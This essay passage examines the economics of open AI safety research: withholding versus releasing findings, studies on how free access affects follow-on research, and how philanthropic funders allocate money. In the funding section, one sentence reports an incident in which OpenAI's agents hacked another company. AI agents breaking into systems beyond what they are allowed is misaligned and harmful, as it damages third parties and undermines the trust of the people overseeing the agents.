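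The essay also cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* article reporting that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. The article is better evidence of a commercial motive, but it concerns AI research in general, not safety research in particular. Two Anthropic researchers told the essay's author that staff were mostly free to publish, though they had to weigh a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it.

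The effort of publishing could by itself explain why a lot of work stays unpublished, as Neuronpedia's slow release suggests. Many small engineering improvements may also not seem worth a paper. One suggestion is to compare how often companies publish safety papers and other papers over time. This would show whether safety work was becoming more secret, but not why.

The clearest evidence of hoarding comes from self-driving cars. In an interview study that the essay cites, people in the industry described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than something to share for the public good. The essay's older examples, General Motors' ignition switches and the Ford Pinto, are less relevant because those companies hid known defects from customers, which is different from keeping a useful method from competitors.

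A law could require companies to publish safety research, but they might respond by relabelling it as capabilities research or doing less of it. An outside auditor could instead read the unpublished work in confidence and judge whether the company had good reasons to withhold it. Whether a company shares findings privately is also evidence of its motives. A company that fears misuse should be willing to share a finding with rivals it trusts, whereas one that wants a commercial advantage has most reason to keep it from those rivals.

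### Delay, partial release and vetted groups

Partnership on AI, a non-profit of companies, researchers and other groups, describes several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It expects full openness to be right in most cases, and warns that a company may use responsibility as an excuse to protect its intellectual property.

Researchers can delay publication until safeguards are ready, until a date they announce in advance, or until an event such as another group nearing the same result. Delay works best when somebody uses the time to fix a weakness. A capability spillover has no fix, so delay only postpones it. That still helps if safety research can catch up in the meantime. Waiting six months to release a finding that would be useful for three years loses about a sixth of its benefit, or roughly $1.7 million of the $10 million in the example.

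Researchers who delay publication can also lose the credit for being first. Partnership on AI suggests that they publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code computed from it that would later prove they had already written it. This would weaken the incentive to publish that David saw in open science.

Under partial release, researchers might publish a paper without its code, or a small model without the large one. In 2019, OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages, smallest version first, because it feared people would use the larger versions to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that code matters most to less skilled users, since experts can rebuild it from the paper. Withholding code may therefore stop some amateur attackers,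 but also students and small safety groups. It would do very little to prevent capability spillovers, because a leading developer usually needs only the idea.

Researchers can also share a finding only with people they have vetted. Suppose they share it with 40 of the 200 safety teams, which together gain $2 million, and the five developers would cause $15 million of harm if they got it. If there is a 10% chance that the finding leaks to the developers, the expected harm is $1.5 million, so sharing it is $500,000 better than telling nobody. At a 20% chance, the expected harm is $3 million, so telling nobody is $1 million better.

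The other 160 teams lose $8 million of benefit. A price above marginal cost causes the same kind of loss, but here excluding people also prevents the harm. The finding is still non-rival but has become excludable, which makes it a club good.

| Approach | Who can use the finding | Kind of good | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone | Public good | Nobody can undo it |
| Delay | At first only its makers, then anyone | Excludable, then a public good | Achieves little unless someone uses the time |
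| Partial release | Anyone, for the published part | Public good in part; the rest is excludable | Experts can rebuild what is missing |
| Vetted group | Members | Club good | Leaks; outsiders cannot check the work |

Vetting takes staff time, and somebody has to decide whom to trust. Someone who finds a software flaw can warn the company responsible for fixing it. Partnership on AI notes that nobody is similarly responsible for people's tendency to believe realistic fake videos, and that anyone can claim to be researching a defence. A group that relied on personal acquaintance would be cheaper to run, but it would exclude newcomers and researchers in other countries, however trustworthy.

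The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, is one attempt at such a group. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through it to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. As *On closed-door AI safety research* points out, the public description does not mention sharing methods for making models safer, and it's unclear how binding the agreement is. A group like this could also require its members to help pay for the research they share. It can exclude a company that refuses, but only while the findings are private, because anyone can use them once they are published.

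## Whether free access increases use and further research

The arguments for releasing safety research and for withholding it both assume that access makes a difference. If most people who could use a finding would soon work it out themselves or would pay for it, free release would add little to its benefits or harms. Sceptics doubt that the price of research matters much compared with the cost of the staff and equipment needed to use it.

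The most useful evidence on whether free access increases use and further research comes from cases in which access changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. Comparing free work with restricted work doesn't settle the question, because the two may differ in quality. Researchers may give away their best work to build a reputation, or a company may restrict only what it expects to sell. The best-studied changes in access come from biology and wartime publishing, not AI.

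### Genes that one company held for two years

The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA, began in 1990. From 1996 its laboratories had to post new sequences online within 24 hours. Celera, a private firm formed in 1998, competed with the public project and in 2001 released a draft that included genes the project had not yet reached. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research, but nobody could pass it on. Firms had to negotiate a licence to develop products from it. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the data, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. The restrictions ended as the public project sequenced the same genes itself, which it finished doing in 2003.

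Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared 1,682 genes that Celera had held with 2,851 others sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on how each Celera gene affects health and other traits, compared with 2.1 for each of the others. About 3% of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. Part of this gap arose because the public project had targeted genes with known medical value first. After accounting for this, Williams estimated that Celera's hold on the genes had reduced research and diagnostic tests by roughly 20% to 30%.

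Williams also followed the same genes over time and found that publications rose in the first year after the restrictions ended. Another comparison used only Celera's genes, of which the public project sequenced 1,047 in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict the year in which the project sequenced it. Yearly publications on the two groups soon converged, but through 2009 researchers still knew less about what the genes in the second group do. The data are consistent with researchers losing a year of progress to the extra year of restriction and never making it up.

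Williams suggests several reasons why firms with promising ideas often failed to license the data from Celera. A firm had to reveal its idea to Celera, which might then pursue the idea itself. Celera also didn't know the firm's costs, which made it hard to agree on a price. Even academics, who were free to use the data, may have held back. One told Williams she wasn't sure whether the terms let her share the data with her own graduate students.

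These results don't show that there was less research overall, because scientists may have worked on other genes instead. They also don't show whether Celera did more good than harm. The public project brought its deadline forward from 2005 to 2003 after Celera entered the race, and Celera might not have entered without the prospect of selling its data. Williams argues only that, once the data existed, a sponsor could have done better by paying Celera a lump sum to release it, much as Kremer proposed for patents.

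### Easier access to mice brought in newcomers

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering research mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics needed costly licences and had to report their progress to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that removed most of these conditions. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee for the mouse.

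Scientists who use an engineered mouse normally cite the article that introduced it, so citations give a rough record of use. A 2009 draft of *Of Mice and Academics*, by Murray, Aghion and colleagues, compared 130 articles about the affected mice with 2,041 about mice that the agreements did not cover. It allowed about two years for new work to appear, and found that yearly citations to the affected articles then rose by 30% relative to the others. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% after that.

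Most of the extra citations came from newcomers. Citations by senior authors who had not cited a particular mouse before rose by 38%. Citations by those who had rose by 13%, an increase too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The new papers also had more keywords that nobody had previously connected with that mouse, a sign that research was going in new directions. Murray and colleagues (2016) add in the published version that scientists did not create fewer new mice after the agreements. They might have created fewer if patent income had been their main motive.

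This supports the argument that access charges most harm people with untested ideas, who can't justify a large cost before they know whether their ideas will work. It also supports the argument for withholding dangerous findings, since openness would bring newcomers to those too.

The agreements removed fees and DuPont's claims on later discoveries, and made the mice available through the Jackson Laboratory, a large non-profit supplier. The 30% is the combined effect of these changes, and there is no way to tell how much of it came from the lower price.

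### Cell lines that became easier to trust

Better access can increase use even when users still have to pay. The American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) stores, tests and distributes cell lines and other biological materials. In the 1980s and 1990s it took over three specialised collections because their hosts were short of money or the scientist in charge had changed jobs, not because the materials had become more popular.

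In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2010) matched 108 articles about these materials with similar articles from the same journals. Depending on the method, they estimated that the transfer raised citations by 57% to 135%. The gain was about 40% in the first years and more than 125% after ten years. The closest related articles by the same authors also gained citations, which suggests that scientists were not just citing these articles in place of others about similar materials.

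Comparing only citation totals would overstate ATCC's effect, because the articles about the transferred materials were already more influential. By one estimate in the study, these articles would have received 112% more citations a year than the matched articles even without the transfer.

The materials were already publicly available and unpatented before the transfer, and ATCC charged an average of $223 for them, so the increase can't have come from making them free. ATCC offered reliability. It checked that each cell line matched its label, which mattered because a vigorous line called HeLa had contaminated dozens of others and cast doubt on decades of cancer research. It also kept the materials alive for the long term and supplied them to all scientists, including their creator's rivals.

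For a safety tool, the equivalent would be testing it, documenting it and keeping it working. If Furman and Stern's result carries over, a sponsor might increase use more by paying for this work than by removing a small fee. The materials that gained most came from articles with a moderate number of earlier citations, so a sponsor who maintained only the most popular tools could miss some of the benefit.

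### German science books at a lower price

In 1942 the US government seized German-owned copyrights and began licensing American publishers to reprint German science books. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2018) studied 334 of these books, 274 in chemistry and 60 in mathematics. The books' prices fell by 25% on average. One multi-volume handbook went from $128 to $84.50.

Biasi and Moser compared English-language citations to the German books with citations to them in other languages, since authors writing in English benefited most from the cheap reprints. The rapid growth of American science could have raised English-language citations to all foreign books, so they made the same comparison for Swiss books, which the United States could not seize because Switzerland was neutral. The two comparisons imply that the programme raised English-language citations to the German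 books by 67%. The increase remained when they excluded books and citations by scientists who had fled from Germany to America.

Books with larger price cuts gained more citations. Each 10% cut was associated with about 45% more, but this is only a rough guide. For the average book, it would imply an increase of more than 110%, well above the 67% that Biasi and Moser found directly. It would be a poor basis for predicting what happens when the price falls to zero.

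By 1956 both rich and poor libraries held the cheaper reprints, while the Swiss books remained concentrated at Yale and Chicago. Citations also rose more among scientists who worked within 25 miles of a library with one of the reprints.

Price mattered less where research needed expensive equipment. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Biasi and Moser report that a 10% price cut was associated with an 88% larger increase in citations in mathematics than in chemistry. Unlike mathematicians, chemists usually need a laboratory as well as the book. This fits the critics' view that rival inputs, including the trained staff who give a laboratory its absorptive capacity, limit the benefits of free knowledge. By analogy, free access should help theoretical work on AI safety more than experiments on the largest models, unless someone also pays for the computing.

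More downloads don't necessarily lead to more research, however, at least in the short run. In a 2008 experiment cited by Biasi and Moser, Davis and colleagues made randomly chosen articles from 11 physiology journals free to read. People downloaded the free articles more often, but other scientists did not cite them more within 12 months. Many of the scientists most likely to cite them probably had subscriptions already. Biasi and Moser think a year may be too short to see the effect, which is plausible, since citations to the mice were still rising several years after the agreements.

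### Why gene patents made little difference

The main evidence on the other side also concerns genes. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2015) examines 15,524 human genes that appeared in American patent applications. Applicants obtained patents on 4,858 and failed to obtain them on the other 10,666. Scientists and drug companies had shown similar interest in both groups before the applications, so the unpatented genes give a fair picture of what would have happened to the patented ones without patents.

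The groups stayed similar afterwards. The estimates rule out a fall or a rise of more than about 2% in scientific publications and in clinical trials. They are less precise for diagnostic tests, where a fall of up to 17% remains possible. Sampat and Williams also used differences in leniency among patent examiners, who are assigned to applications largely by chance. This less precise method also showed no important effect.

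Celera's restrictions and gene patents both gave companies control over genes, but only Celera's restrictions held back research. Sampat and Williams think disclosure explains the difference. The patent office published the gene sequences in both successful and unsuccessful applications, so everyone could study them, whereas Celera restricted the data itself. Comparing the two groups of applications therefore measures the effect of a legal right to exclude when the data is already open.

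Companies also seem to have managed to license gene patents from one another. Businesses filed 96% of the applications, and there was little litigation. Sampat and Williams warn that the result may not apply to other inventions, because the rules on disclosing gene sequences are unusually strict. They add that abolishing a type of patent could backfire if companies turned to secrecy. Celera relied on its restrictive contracts when it could not get patents.

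The mice help test this explanation because DuPont did use patents to control who could get them and on what terms. Before the agreements, Cre-lox mice were very hard to obtain, while Onco mice were available with conditions on later use. After the agreements, citations rose by 47% for Cre-lox and 27% for Onco. The larger rise for Cre-lox is what one would expect if getting the mice mattered most, but the sample included only 28 Cre-lox mice.

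| Study | Situation before the change | Change | Effect on later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Gene data under a restrictive contract | Data became public | Restrictions had reduced it by 20–30% |
| Murray and colleagues | Mice scarce or under costly licences | Simple form and small fee | 30% more citations |
| Furman and Stern | Cell lines in specialised collections | Tested supply, for a fee | 57–135% more citations |
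| Biasi and Moser | Expensive books | Prices fell by 25% | 67% more citations |
| Sampat and Williams | Patent applications on genes | Patent granted or not; data public either way | Little or none |

The effects are large where people had trouble getting something they could use, and close to zero where everyone already had it. For AI safety, this suggests that outsiders' access to working code, data and instructions matters more than who holds the legal rights to them. A company could deter many more researchers by keeping its code private than by patenting a method and publishing it in full.

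### What $8.8 trillion of free software means

Another way to judge free release is to estimate what the work is worth to its existing users. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou tried this for widely used open-source software in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024). Economists usually value a product by multiplying its price by its sales, which gives zero for a free program. The three researchers instead estimated what the software would cost to write, according to heise online's *Harvard study*.

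In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the study estimates the software's supply-side value, the cost of writing it once, at $4.15 billion. It estimates the demand-side value, the cost if every company that uses the software had to write its own copy, at $8.8 trillion. A summary of the study, *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024), gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the demand-side value.

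The estimates differ so much because the larger one counts the same work again for each user. If package i costs c_i to write and n_i companies use it, then roughly

supply-side value = Σ c_i

demand-side value = Σ n_i c_i.

Dividing the second by the first gives an average of about 2,100 companies using each package, with expensive packages counting for more. The gap therefore measures non-rivalry, since a package written once serves a couple of thousand companies.

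Users would lose less than the $8.8 trillion if the software stopped being free. A company would lose the value of the software to it or the cost of the cheapest alternative, whichever was smaller. Many companies would buy a commercial product, share the cost of a new version with others or do without. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimate that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now, and many would surely decide not to.

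The difference can be large, as with the interpretability library from the earlier example. If each of the 500 teams had to produce its own for $120,000 a year, they would spend $60 million a year in total. But the library is worth only $490,000 a year to all the teams together, less than a hundredth of that. No team values it at more than $1,500, so none would spend $120,000 to replace it.

A total of this kind also cannot show a sponsor what to fund next. About 3,000 programmers wrote the code that accounts for 96% of the demand-side value, so the average is a poor guide to the value of a typical project. The method also values software by its cost and its number of users, so a test that only three laboratories run would score very low, even if it prevented an accident that would have harmed millions of people.

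### Who uses open safety tools

The evidence on AI safety tools consists mostly of usage counts and testimonials from users. TransformerLens, for example, is a library for studying the inner workings of language models. In a 2025 comment on Manifund, a supporter wrote that more than 500 public code repositories relied on it, including some from Meta, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. Another commenter said it had been invaluable in creating ARENA, a training course. The comments supported a funding request, so they probably emphasise successes, but anyone can look up the repositories.

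Having 500 dependent projects is unusual. Koren and colleagues report about 13.4 million JavaScript code repositories, but fewer than 400,000 projects that are ever used as a component of another. The comparison is loose because TransformerLens is written in a different programming language, Python. Still, most published code attracts no attention at all, and TransformerLens clearly has attracted some.

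Anthropic, METR and government bodies in Britain and the United States also use Petri, Inspect or related tools. These organisations can judge a tool well and could build their own, so their choice is good evidence that the tools are useful. It is weaker evidence that free release mattered, because Anthropic would have had Petri anyway and METR could perhaps have paid for Inspect.

Each of these counts is an imperfect measure of use. Counts of dependent repositories include abandoned student exercises and leave out companies' private code, where some of the most important use may take place. Download counts can rise because automated systems repeatedly install the same package, or because an AI agent chose a package its user has never heard of. Citations measured use of the mice well because biologists routinely cite the article behind a mouse they use, but researchers may cite software libraries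 less reliably.

Even a perfect count of the projects that use a free library would not show how many would have happened without its free release. Suppose that 500 projects use the library, and that 450 of them would otherwise have used a different one or written their own code. Free release then made only 50 projects possible, and its main benefit was to save the other 450 teams some work. If those numbers were reversed, free release would have made 450 projects possible, but the count would still be 500. Several alternatives to TransformerLens now exist, including interp-engine and the NDIF service, so for many projects the first case may be closer to the truth.

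### Testing the effect on safety research

None of these usage figures has a comparison group, so they don't show how much of the use would have occurred without free release. The studies of genes and mice suggest how researchers could estimate this better.

A recent change to TransformerLens could help test whether making models easier to study leads to more research on them. Version 2 supported about 200 models, and somebody had to adapt the code for each new design. The developers say that the test release of version 3 can in principle load almost 5,000. Because the redesign added thousands of models at once, most were not chosen for their popularity. A researcher could count the interpretability papers on each model before and after the change, and compare the newly supported models with those already supported. The comparison would have to match models by age and size, since interest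 in any model fades as better ones appear. Like the study of cell lines, this would measure the effect of easier use, not of a lower price.

A lottery would give a clearer answer about price. Suppose a service that gives researchers access to the insides of very large models can offer 100 free places, and 200 teams apply. The service could draw lots, give the winners free access and charge the others the full cost of the computing they use. No team would be worse off than if there were no free places. After three years, researchers would compare everything the two groups had published, including work done without the service, because teams without free access might have done equally good research on smaller models.

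A trial of this size could detect only a large effect. If 30% of the paying group published a relevant paper, the trial would probably detect a rate of 50% in the free-access group as a difference, but not a rate of 40%. The result would also hold only for teams interested enough to apply. It would underestimate the benefit if the winners shared their results with the losers, as researchers often do.

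With 300 applicants, the service could give another 100 teams both free access and regular help from an engineer. If those teams published much more than the teams with free access alone, the main obstacle would be a lack of expertise, and sponsors would do better to pay for training and support than for more free tools.

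## Who pays for open safety research and who should choose

Charitable funders pay for much of the safety research done outside companies, and a small number of people decide where most of that money goes. Some are full-time specialists at a large foundation, while others are part-time advisers or researchers with a budget to give away as they see fit.

### One funder supplies most of the money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It gave roughly 70% of the 2025 total in the table below.

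| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10 million | No estimate |
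| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | No estimate |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million |

Many of these figures are estimates from public information. Some money appears twice, because one funder may give through another. The totals also include lobbying, journalism, training courses and research that nobody outside the organisation will see, so they are a poor guide to how much goes to free research outputs.

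Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower figure for 2025, $351 million, which covers technical safety research, security and efforts to bring people into the field. The $400 million comes from adding up published grants and probably includes some work outside these areas. The funder is growing very fast, and in August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than its own figure for all of 2025.

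Coefficient Giving made 226 grants in 2025 and Manifund made 234, but the average grant was about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving and $26,000 at Manifund. A maintainer who needs $13,000 for two months' work is asking for a typical amount for Manifund, but less than a hundredth of a typical Coefficient Giving grant.

Governments pay for some open research too. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund that the institute runs with partners. Users can also pay maintainers directly through services such as GitHub Sponsors.

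Much of the new money comes from wealth made in AI. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, forecast that this wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. He assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both sell shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so, according to Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. For comparison, 80,000 Hours guesses in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that philanthropists had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026.

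Chen, who founded Manifund, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Chen suspects that several large safety funders, including Moskovitz, have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash could cut the budgets of many maintainers at once, even though their tools would still need repairs. One commenter thought safety funding might matter less then, since AI progress would probably have slowed.

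Stan also worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their share prices. For example, Redwood Research, which relies on Coefficient Giving for funding, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company. A donor who holds AI shares may not interfere with research, but could lose money if the research makes investors nervous.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

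How much is worth spending depends on the size of the risk, how far money can reduce it, and what people would give up to avoid it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, combines these in one model. An average person divides their income between consumption, c, and safety spending, x, to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV.

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, δ(x) is the chance that AI kills everyone, V is the value of the person's life after the danger has passed, and β discounts the future. The person should keep spending on safety until another dollar would bring more satisfaction if spent on consumption.

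The model assumes diminishing returns. Once the country has spent k years' worth of national income on safety, the remaining risk is, in an equivalent form of Jones's equation,

δ = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^k.

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's national income would remove. In the main example, δ₀ is 1% and φ and ξ are both one half, so spending a year's income would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

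Jones values a life at $10 million, a standard figure in American government and about 180 times average yearly consumption. Jones also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years and that people care only about their own lives. Jones then finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of national income on safety every year for ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67%.

Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income a year. In about a third of the runs, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

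These percentages look too high for the assumed risks. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years' income and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values a person's remaining life at about 120 years' consumption when the danger arrives, so the reduction is worth only about 0.4 years' income. The March 2025 draft seems to compare one year's spending with the benefit of ten years' spending. With the full cost included, the same formula gives optimal spending of zero at a 1% risk, 8.3% of income at a 5% risk, and 15.8% at a 10% risk.

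Very large spending is therefore justified only if the risk is several per cent or if we have some concern for future generations. Many experts think the risk is that high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although none of the questions was specifically about the next ten years.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a different model and conclude that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, even if the risk is at the low end of AI experts' estimates. But they assume that this payment would eliminate the risk, so their figure is the value of complete safety, which no one can provide.

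Actual spending is far lower. One per cent of American national income is about $290 billion a year, while the funders in the table expect to give less than $2 billion in 2026. Companies and governments also spend money, but far less than the difference.

Free-riding accounts for much of the gap. At a 5% risk, the first dollar given would buy Americans as a whole about $2 worth of safety, but the person who gave it would get less than a hundred-millionth of a dollar's worth. In Jones's model, the average person pays because everyone else does too.

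Another reason is doubt about what the money would achieve. Nobody has measured ξ, and the field could not quickly find enough skilled people to spend hundreds of billions of dollars well. Donors also have alternatives. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) pointed out that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, far below the $10 million in Jones's calculation. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing governments, which routinely use such figures to protect their own citizens. That is a fair defence of the method, but it gives private donors little reason to choose AI safety over malaria charities.

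Jones also asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* considers whether a company should take computing for safety from its customers or from research that makes its models more powerful. Slowing that research delays both better models and the release of the research's computing to customers. If customers could use all of that released computing at once, the paper's main example favours taking computing for safety from customers. But in one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of computing costs were for purposes other than serving customers. With a share that large, taking computing from research on more powerful models would sacrifice less. In either case, the results become public only if the company agrees to publish them.

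### What full-time grantmakers can do

Specialists have time to learn a field, and they can improve a project before they pay for it. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, a grantmaker describes spending most of the working week trying to get better proposals, for example by writing descriptions of research the foundation would like to fund, suggesting topics to promising researchers and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. Safety tools need upkeep, much of which few researchers would think to propose, so a specialist who asked for it could make a real difference.

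Large foundations can also make long commitments. Coefficient Giving recently approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. A maintainer with three years of funding, unlike one living on two-month grants, can promise users that a library will still work next year, and can hire and train a successor.

A funder that pays most of a project's costs can insist on conditions. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution explains that $52 million of the money depends on successful hiring and on how much computing the organisation needs. A funder could require free release in the same way, for instance by holding back the last third of a grant until the code and instructions were public. A donor who contributes $3,000 to a $30,000 project has much less power to demand that, and may not have time to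 check that the code works.

Resolution also plans to give a little of its money to other researchers and to shared infrastructure it depends on. This is one way for large users to pay for free tools, if they choose to.

The main weakness of relying on specialists is how few there are. A recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that someone new to Coefficient Giving's AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. To speed up grantmaking, the foundation now requires only one person besides the lead investigator to approve a typical grant. If those two people undervalue maintenance, many tools could go unmaintained.

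Even a good specialist grantmaker may have to turn down good projects. Coefficient Giving says it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, decides not to fund. Because one funder supplies most of the money, applicants it rejects have few other funders to approach.

### How the S-process combines several opinions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It combines the judgements of temporary advisers, called recommenders, using a method called the S-process (short for "simulation process"). The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve recommenders.

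Organisations apply, and some receive a quick advance called a speculation grant. Approval for an advance also guarantees a full evaluation. Each recommender then draws a curve for each application, showing how valuable the first dollar would be, how much less valuable each further dollar would be, and when more money would be useless. The recommenders vote on which applications to discuss, argue about them, and revise their curves. Tallinn draws similar curves to decide how much money to entrust to each recommender.

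Software then simulates the giving. The recommenders take turns, and on each turn the software assigns $1,000 to the project where that recommender thinks it would do the most good, given what every project has received so far. Tallinn can adjust the results before paying.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $60,000 each and take turns allocating it. Ana values the first dollar for an interpretability library at 10 and the first dollar for a benchmark at 6. The value she places on each additional dollar falls steadily, reaching zero once the library has $100,000 or the benchmark has $60,000. Ben thinks the library is useless, but he values the first dollar for the benchmark at 8, falling to zero at $80,000. Ana funds the library on every turn and Ben funds the benchmark, so each project gets $60,000. If both had to approve every grant, the library would get nothing.

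The method therefore rewards projects that one person strongly supports, even if others see no point in them. In 2025 the recommenders assigned about $1.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Three of the twelve, in a group called the Freedom Track, assigned all but $46,000 of it. A committee looking for agreement might well have given the institute very little.

The curves can put small software projects at a disadvantage. When Tallinn's fund used the process in 2021, each curve fell in a straight line unless a recommender changed it. Suppose the first dollar given to either of two projects is worth 10, but one project can use $100,000 and the other $1 million. If the money runs out when another dollar is worth 5, the first project gets $50,000 and the second gets $500,000. A maintainer who needed exactly $100,000 for a salary would get half of it, while an organisation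 with vaguer plans to expand would get $500,000. Recommenders who notice the problem can correct it by changing the curves.

Recommenders may not have time to assess every application carefully. Zvi (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports that the core of the fund's process has hardly changed since 2021, but that the latest round had more than 200 applications even after an initial filter. The fund expects each recommender to work for about 30 hours, which allows about nine minutes per application and no time for meetings. Zvi, a recommender in four rounds, has often worked much longer and still felt short of time.

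Lightcone Commons, launched in 2026, opens the S-process to other donors and lets evaluators ignore applications outside their areas. According to Lightcone Commons, investors want to be first to back a good company, but donors want to be last because they can free-ride on one another. It therefore splits the cost of a project among the donors who want it, in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If one donor is giving $900,000 and another $100,000, they pay $45,000 and $5,000 towards a $50,000 library. This removes some of the incentive to wait, but a donor can still free-ride by staying out of the round or pretending not to want the library.

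### How Manifund lets individuals choose

Regranting gives individual choosers more freedom than the S-process does, because nobody combines their opinions. In Manifund's programme, donors pay into a fund that Manifund divides among people it trusts, called regrantors. Their budgets are usually $50,000 to $400,000, according to Richardson (2025) in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*. Manifund began the programme in 2023 with about $2 million, borrowing the idea from the FTX Future Fund, as it explained at the launch.

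A researcher then posts a public request describing the work and its cost, often at a regrantor's suggestion. The regrantor decides how much to give and usually publishes the reasons and any conflict of interest. Manifund approves the grant and sends the money, sometimes within days. Regrantors who choose well may get a larger budget.

Manifund (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. A professional with $30 million to spend has already funded the best projects they know of by the time they reach the last $100,000. A researcher with a small budget may know of an excellent idea from a student no foundation has met. The argument is persuasive as long as the small grants go to projects that specialists would miss. It also costs little to let a new regrantor try, since a bad choice wastes thousands of dollars, not millions.

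Publishing the reasons for a grant also helps. A small donor can read why an expert supported a project and add to the grant, and a researcher can show the expert's comments to other funders. Manifund (2025) thinks early comments by two regrantors probably helped the research group Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Speed is less of an advantage than it used to be. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after its first conversation with the founder. But a large foundation is most likely to move that fast for famous applicants, and this founder had won a Fields Medal.

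Regrantors have spent fairly little on shared software. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, they made 146 grants worth $2 million in the cycle that began in April 2025. TransformerLens, SAELens, Inspect and Inspect Evals together received about $95,000, less than 5% of the total. A feature film about humans gradually losing control to AI received $100,000. The film may be worth the money, but regrantors don't necessarily fill the gap in maintenance funding, even though they are close to the people who do the work.

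### Two tools that started with small grants

TransformerLens is an exception to the general neglect. In mid-2025 its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, asked for $13,000 to spend two months working on a way to load new models without rewriting them for the library. Meyer would receive $10,000, and Fabian, a contributor Meyer was mentoring, would receive $3,000. A total of $30,000 would let Meyer maintain the library for the rest of the year.

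The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave the whole $13,000 that July. Two other regrantors, Ryan Kidd and Austin Chen, added $3,000 and $2,000. Nanda had created TransformerLens and suggested that Meyer apply, and disclosed that several of Nanda's own projects would benefit. An outsider would not have had this conflict of interest, but might not have known that users kept complaining about this problem.

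Meyer delivered a test release of version 3, which covered about 90% of what people did with the old version. In a progress report on Manifund, Meyer wrote that somebody had agreed to pay for full-time development until the end of the year, but did not say who. The small grant seems to have paid for the promised work and helped keep the project going until larger funding arrived. It did not give TransformerLens a permanent income, which the library will need because it has to be updated for every new model.

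Neuronpedia started with even less money, a $2,500 grant in July 2023 from Chen and another regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch. It was the project's first outside funding, when it was still a plan for a game. Johnny Lin later turned it into the interpretability website whose tools Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use. Chen and Abramovitch also gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, who used it to release SAELens and later worked with Lin.

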